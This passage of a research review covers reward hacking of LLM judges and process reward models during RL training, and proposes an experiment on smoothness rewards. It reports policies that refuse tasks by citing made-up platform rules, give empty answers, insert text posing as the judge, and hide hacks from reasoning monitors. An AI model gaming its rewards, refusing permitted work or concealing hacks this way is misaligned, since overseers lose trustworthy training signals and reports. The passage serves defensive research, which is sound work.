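A more careful judge might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's.

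On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge performed about equally well. Agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect, was 87.8 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately and 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. But policies trained against any judge that scored immediately eventually earned almost perfect scores from that judge while their scores from the large model fell. Bigger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. When policies were trained against the reasoning judges, their scores from the large model kept rising.

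Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse requests by citing a rule that didn't exist. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned the request. All 100 responses they inspected used this strategy.

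The strategy also worked on judges that had no role in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large model's instructions to target the strategy, but the model still gave the responses high scores.

The reasoning judges needed good examples to learn from. Two judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the large model, and the policies trained against them exploited them in the usual way. Giving an immediate judge a detailed marking scheme for each request didn't help either, though it raised the judge's agreement with the large model to 89.7.

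These judges give one score to a whole response, so the experiment can't show how steady their confidence would be from step to step. But it did show that agreement on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how reliable a judge would be in training. The correlations between steadiness and correctness may not hold in training either, because researchers measured most of them on solutions from policies that weren't rewarded for looking steady.

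The fake refusals also emerged slowly. The policies' scores from the large model rose gradually for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked on almost any request. If a run had ended at step 500, its scores would have looked like modest but real improvement.

### When every solution scores highly

GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of solutions, so a judge can become less useful when it gives every solution nearly the same high score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of science questions. Each question has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The main judges are *probes*, simple classifiers that read a frozen language model's activations and estimate the probability that a response meets each criterion.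 The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

The table compares three judges used to train the same policy. Accuracy is an F1 score on a fixed set of responses. The next two columns come from eight groups of four responses late in training. The last column gives the trained policy's score from GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the training judges. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

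| Judge | Accuracy | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The larger probe was the most accurate on fixed responses, but the policy trained against it was the worst of the three. The probe gave every response in all eight groups a reward above 0.95. In the separate final evaluation, GPT-4o gave a zero to one of that policy's responses, which contained repeated fragments of the text that normally introduces an assistant's turn.

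Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probe left GRPO too little variation to learn from. But if their version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as the usual one does, the policy would still get a strong signal, based on tiny differences in the judge's scores that may have nothing to do with quality. Eight groups from one point in training are also too few to establish that saturation caused the worse result. The policy might first have found a style that the probe overrated, which then led to saturation.

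Saturation would make a smoothness term more influential. Suppose a designer subtracts one hundredth of each solution's standard deviation from its reward. If two solutions' standard deviations differ by 0.05, the penalty shifts their rewards relative to each other by 0.0005. That is negligible in an ordinary group, but it equals the typical spread of the judge's own rewards in the larger probe's groups. A very small weight on steadiness could then affect the update as much as the judge's rewards do.

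If a step-level judge saturated in this way, its scores would also barely fluctuate, so a penalty on fluctuation couldn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

### What this means for smoothness rewards

No published experiment appears to train a policy on a smoothness reward and then measure how much the policy exploits it. The PROGRS ablations compare accuracy with and without the fluctuation penalty, but they don't test whether the policy gained reward without reasoning better. The collapses under self-confidence rewards come from rewarding high confidence, so they don't show what happens when only steadiness is rewarded.

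Existing results make some forms of exploitation more plausible. Policies trained with ordinary GRPO learned to give empty answers and append problems within about 100 training steps, without anyone designing an attack. Policies also changed how many reasoning steps they wrote when the reward depended on that number. If a smoothness formula rewards an equally simple behavior enough, training will probably find it too.

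Adding a smoothness penalty to these rewards would not necessarily have made the results worse. The penalty would have left the empty sentence's reward unchanged and removed most of the gain from a misleading ending. The appended problem would still have increased the reward, but mainly because the extra steps raise the average score, which would happen without the penalty.

A related risk is that the policy changes what it writes while its behaviour stays the same or gets worse. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini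 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

A smoothness reward also affects how the policy writes its reasoning. If the judge's score dips whenever the policy marks a step as a guess, the policy can avoid the dip by guessing without marking it. The scores become steadier, but readers are less likely to find the weak step.

An outcome reward should limit the damage, and most of the failures in this section occurred without one. But PROGRS still relies entirely on the judge in groups where every answer is wrong. If that judge had the same weakness as the Qwen PRM, the first solution that was just one empty sentence would get the highest advantage in its group.

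## Reward designs and tests that resist exploitation

Nearly all the evidence on how to prevent reward hacking comes from process rewards without a smoothness term, so we have to work out from the formulas how well each measure would protect a smoothness reward. Every measure seems to leave the policy at least one way to earn a steady score.

### Limiting which solutions earn the bonus

One precaution is to give the bonus only for right answers, as ERR+ does. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on programming problems in *ReCode*, using a judge that gives the whole reasoning a single score between 0 and 1. To train the judge, they had a language model improve some pieces of reasoning and damage others, for example by inserting a factual error. The policy gets 1 point for the right format and, if its code passes every test, another point plus the judge's score.

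When Fan and colleagues included the judge's score in the reward for failing code too, the score rose to almost 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the policy's coding stopped improving. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than the strict rule, which counts the score only for passing code. With the strict rule, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% without the judge.

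The policy can still exploit the bonus when its answers are right. In the earlier 12-step example, a check lowered the PROGRS process score from 0.80 to 0.74. Suppose the designer uses that score as the bonus in the *ReCode* reward, and a policy writes eight solutions, one of which includes this check. If four of the others are wrong, the solution with the check gets an advantage of +0.95, only slightly below the +1.02 that the other right ones get. If all eight are right, the check lowers its solution's advantage far more, as in the earlier group of eight right answers, so the policy would learn to drop checks on the problems it usually solves.

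Centring, as in PROGRS, removes the general bonus for wrong answers but still favours the steadiest wrong solution in each group. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes a reward in which the judge can only reduce credit. Text in steps it considers correct keeps the advantage it would get from the outcome reward alone, and text in steps it considers incorrect gets less. Padding a solution with correct steps therefore earns no bonus, but hiding a mistake in a long step still helps if the judge misses it.

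A designer can also phase the process reward out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that edits videos. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. Truncation ended 44.1% of the attempts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. On three types of editing task, the average score was 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, the model gained 0.141 over its untrained score instead of 0.050. But a learned habit that doesn't affect the outcome, such as adding a confident closing line, could survive the change because the outcome reward doesn't penalize it.

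### Using fluctuation to decide what to check

If unsteady scores sometimes mark errors, a designer can use them to choose which solutions to check more closely, without rewarding steadiness. A slower judge, a program that recomputes the arithmetic, or a person could do the checking.

The earlier made-up policy solved 60% of problems, and 80% of its right solutions but only 40% of its wrong ones were steady. Out of 100 solutions, 36 are unsteady, and 24 of those are wrong. Checking only the unsteady solutions would cover 24 of the 40 wrong ones, while checking 36 solutions at random would cover about 14.

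Steady wrong solutions escape the checks, and this matters more if the results affect the reward. A policy that loses reward for failing a check can avoid the loss by keeping the judge's score steady, which indirectly restores the smoothness reward. To remove this incentive, the designer could check a random tenth of the steady solutions and penalize those that fail ten times as heavily. A wrong solution then has the same expected penalty whether it is steady or not, but rare, large penalties make training noisier.

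Discarding solutions with unsteady scores is cruder, and it did badly in the one test that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues ran. With groups of four, removing them before the update gave 63.0% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. The two methods differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but it does discard correct solutions when the judge's scores for them are unsteady.

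### Training a PRM without labels

A PRM may be easy to exploit because of the labels it learned from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a way to train one without step labels or known answers. A general language model reads a solution with a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the proposed error. The probabilities it gives to these signs measure how plausible that position is for the first error.

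Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.4 after step 3. An error at step 3 has a plausibility of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43. The alternatives are no error (0.29), an error at step 2 (0.18) and an error at step 1 (0.10). The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It trains a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score.

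The resulting PRM had an average F1 score of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The researchers then trained policies with this PRM and, separately, with one they had trained on human labels for the same solutions. The reward was approximately the lowest step score. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

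| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 43.2 | 52.6 |
| PRM with human labels | 45.8, then collapsed | Collapsed within 50 updates |
| PRM without labels | 47.3 | 54.3 |

With the label-free PRM, both policies finished training with no sign of reward hacking. A third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs. Under the PRM with human labels, it began to give empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates. Under the label-free PRM, after about 100 updates, it learned to write one correct opening step and stop. These single steps earned scores of 0.94 to 0.99.

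Using the minimum therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, and it also favours solutions with fewer steps. If every step has a 5% chance of an undeserved low score, a 12-step solution has a 46% chance of at least one, compared with 5% for a one-step solution. A fluctuation penalty would add to the incentive to write fewer steps.

To find out why the label-free PRM was harder to exploit, the researchers used its verdicts as labels and trained another PRM on them in the ordinary way. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead put a complete solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, although they changed the exploit rather than removing it.

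The same experiments also added an outcome reward, based on known answers, on 10% of the problems. With the human-labelled PRM, all three policies still collapsed, and the smallest did so sooner. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, by contrast, known answers for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable. This may be because they gave the right answer to the judge, which could then reject a bad solution. In the PRM experiments, the outcome reward was added to the PRM's, so an empty answer kept its PRM reward of about 0.65 even on problems with known answers.

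### Training a PRM against an adversary

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a PRM together with a generator that is trained to fool it. The generator rewrites a correct step. It gets +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to find subtler mistakes. In one problem about dice, it went from miscounting the odd faces to taking a simple average of probabilities that should have had different weights.

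Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget older errors. Juneja and colleagues used the finished PRM to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO. The ReST-MCTS PRM in the table is an earlier design that gets its labels from a tree search.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
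| Before training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Outcome only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

These gains are large, but final accuracies can't show whether the policy also learned to exploit the PRM. The method should help a smoothness reward, because a judge that detects subtle errors is less likely to keep its confidence steady through them. But the generator loses a point whenever its step is correct, so it isn't rewarded for filler, restatements or empty openings. The PRM therefore never learns to mark these down, so a policy could still use them to exploit it.

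The PRM also missed some real errors, such as applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. Its labels may also be flawed. An automatic rule marks a rewritten step as right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. A valid but unusual step could fail that comparison, and the PRM might then give low scores to novel approaches.

### Giving the judge a critic

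In debate training, the judge reads an opponent's criticism along with the solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the same policy writes a solution as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. A weaker, frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

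Without a critic, accuracy on new competition-style problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. More than halfway through training, nearly every solution contained text presented as coming from the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to there. With training on known answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

Debate probably explains some of this stability, but the comparison isn't quite even. Kenton and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. These differences don't easily explain the higher peak, though.

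Debate also needs a limit on how much the critic writes. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues restricted its criticism to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The judge in these experiments gives one verdict per solution, so there is no series of scores to smooth. If a designer held a debate about every step, the critic could point out empty steps and missing justifications. But it would also attack anything tentative, and the solver might respond by leaving out guesses and checks, which would also make the judge's scores steadier.

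In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked a solver without a critic to write numbered steps within length limits, and accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. This result is a little discouraging, because fixing step lengths is an obvious defence against a policy that manipulates its steps by splitting or merging them.

### Detecting answers that come too early

A policy can earn a steady score by settling on an answer in its first line, and two tests check for this. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) interrupt the policy after each step and make it begin its final answer. They measure the entropy of the next token and treat low entropy as confidence in the answer. A solution is suspicious if its average confidence across the steps is high.

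They tried this on models that took one of three shortcuts: following an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, finding the answer disguised as a question number, or exploiting a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of 5. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, the test ranked a shortcut above an honest solution 78%, 87% and about 90% of the time, respectively. Asking the model whether its answer would pass was worse than guessing, at 28%, 44% and 47%, because the model tended to report less confidence when it was taking a shortcut.

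A policy that favours one answer from start to finish gets CoVo's highest consistency, but looks most suspicious under Zhang and colleagues' test. Early confidence can be legitimate, since a good policy may reach the answer to an easy problem at once, so the test would be more informative on problems that the policy gets wrong. The test also measures only one token. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a policy that assigns high probability to 2 as the first digit looks committed to an answer, even if its probability is split between 24 and 204.

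The other test, TRACE, checks whether an early answer would already earn the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cut the reasoning off at various points, force an answer each time and record the average reward. They plot it against the share of the reasoning used and take the area under the curve. The area is near 0 for a model that needs all its reasoning and near 1 for one that could have answered immediately. They flag a solution if its area is larger than the starting policy's average.

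For models that had learned to exploit leaked answers to mathematics problems, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. TRACE is slower than the entropy test because it samples several answers at every cut.

TRACE should catch some kinds of padding. Suppose a policy can first give the right answer 80% of the way through a solution, so the area is about 0.2. If it doubles the length by adding filler at the end, that point moves to 40% and the area rises to 0.6. But removing a final check lowers the area. If a solution reaches its answer at 70% and then checks it, the area is 0.3. Without the check, the area falls to nearly 0, so the less careful solution looks more honest.

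Either test might stop working if it became part of the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that a policy penalised for a large area would learn to reveal the exploit only at the end of its reasoning, though they haven't tested this. It seems safer to use both tests only for monitoring.

### Other checks during training

A second judge that never affects the reward can show whether rising scores reflect better reasoning. If the training judge's average score on new problems rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the second judge's stays at 0.6, the policy has probably learned something specific to the training judge. Agreement between the judges is less informative because they may share a weakness. For example, the fake refusals described earlier fooled judges that had no role in training. Known answers to even a few hundred problems would also help. Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts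 with known answers and found that, without a critic, the match got steadily worse as the reward rose.

If the judge forecasts success, the movement identity provides another test. Suppose its scores start at 0.5 and end at 0.9 or 0.1 equally often. The squared changes should add up to 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16, on average. If every solution instead moves in four equal steps of 0.1, the squared changes add up to only 0.04. The judge's scores are then too smooth, because each rise predicts another. Noise can hide this, since a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score would add about 0.08 to the total.

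Scores that never move need a different version of the test. If the judge gives every step 0.9, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero, so the judge passes. The designer can add the real outcome as a final score of 1 or 0. A calibrated judge at 0.9 should then have an average squared change of 0.09. If only half the solutions are right, the average is 0.41, which shows that the judge is overconfident.

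Tracking how often the policy corrects itself would also be useful. In the video-editing experiment, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* found that the policy reflected on its work more often when the process reward faded out than when its weight stayed fixed. But a simple count of corrections is ambiguous, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes to correct, and any policy can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. A cleaner measure would be to plant the same errors in partial solutions throughout training and record how often the policy fixes them.

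### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of a smoothness term from the effect of the judge's average score, researchers could train the same starting policy against the same frozen judge with four rewards:

- the mean step score,
- the mean minus a penalty on variance,
- the penalty alone,
- the mean minus the same penalty, calculated after shuffling the step scores.

The average variance within windows of three steps would work, as the table shows for three made-up solutions. Shuffling the steps doesn't change the variance of a whole solution, so that measure wouldn't be suitable.

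| Step scores | Mean | Window variance | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling the scores before computing the penalty still penalizes spread but removes the reward for arranging the scores well. If the shuffled and ordered penalties help equally, the benefit comes mostly from less varied scores rather than smooth progress. If jumps move to window boundaries only under the ordered penalty, the policy is exploiting the windows.

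Each of the four rewards should be tested with and without an outcome reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) combines the two by giving a weight of λ to the mean step score and 1 − λ to whether the answer is right, and each of the other three rewards can replace the mean in this formula. Adding a policy trained on outcomes alone makes nine conditions. The training algorithm should subtract each group's average reward but not divide by the group's standard deviation, because dividing would cancel out the penalty's weight in the condition that uses the penalty alone.

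The researchers would measure accuracy, a second judge's scores, the share of planted errors that the policy fixes, and the number and length of its steps. If the penalty improves reasoning, accuracy and the second judge's scores should be higher with it than with the mean alone, and the policy should fix at least as many planted errors. If the policy is exploiting the penalty, the training judge's scores will get steadier while those three measures stay flat or fall. In that case, fewer and longer steps would suggest that the policy is merging steps, and many short ones would suggest padding or splitting.

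The starting policy should solve perhaps half of the training problems, so that it has a chance to earn the reward without exploiting it. Training should also continue well after accuracy stops rising, because several of the collapses described earlier happened late.

Detecting small differences would require many runs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, accuracy on MATH-500 typically had a standard deviation of about one point between runs. With three runs per condition, two averages would have to differ by about 2.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With ten runs per condition, they would have to differ by only about 0.9 points, but the nine conditions would then take 90 runs. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, like the one in the main PROGRS experiments, would keep the amount of compute manageable.
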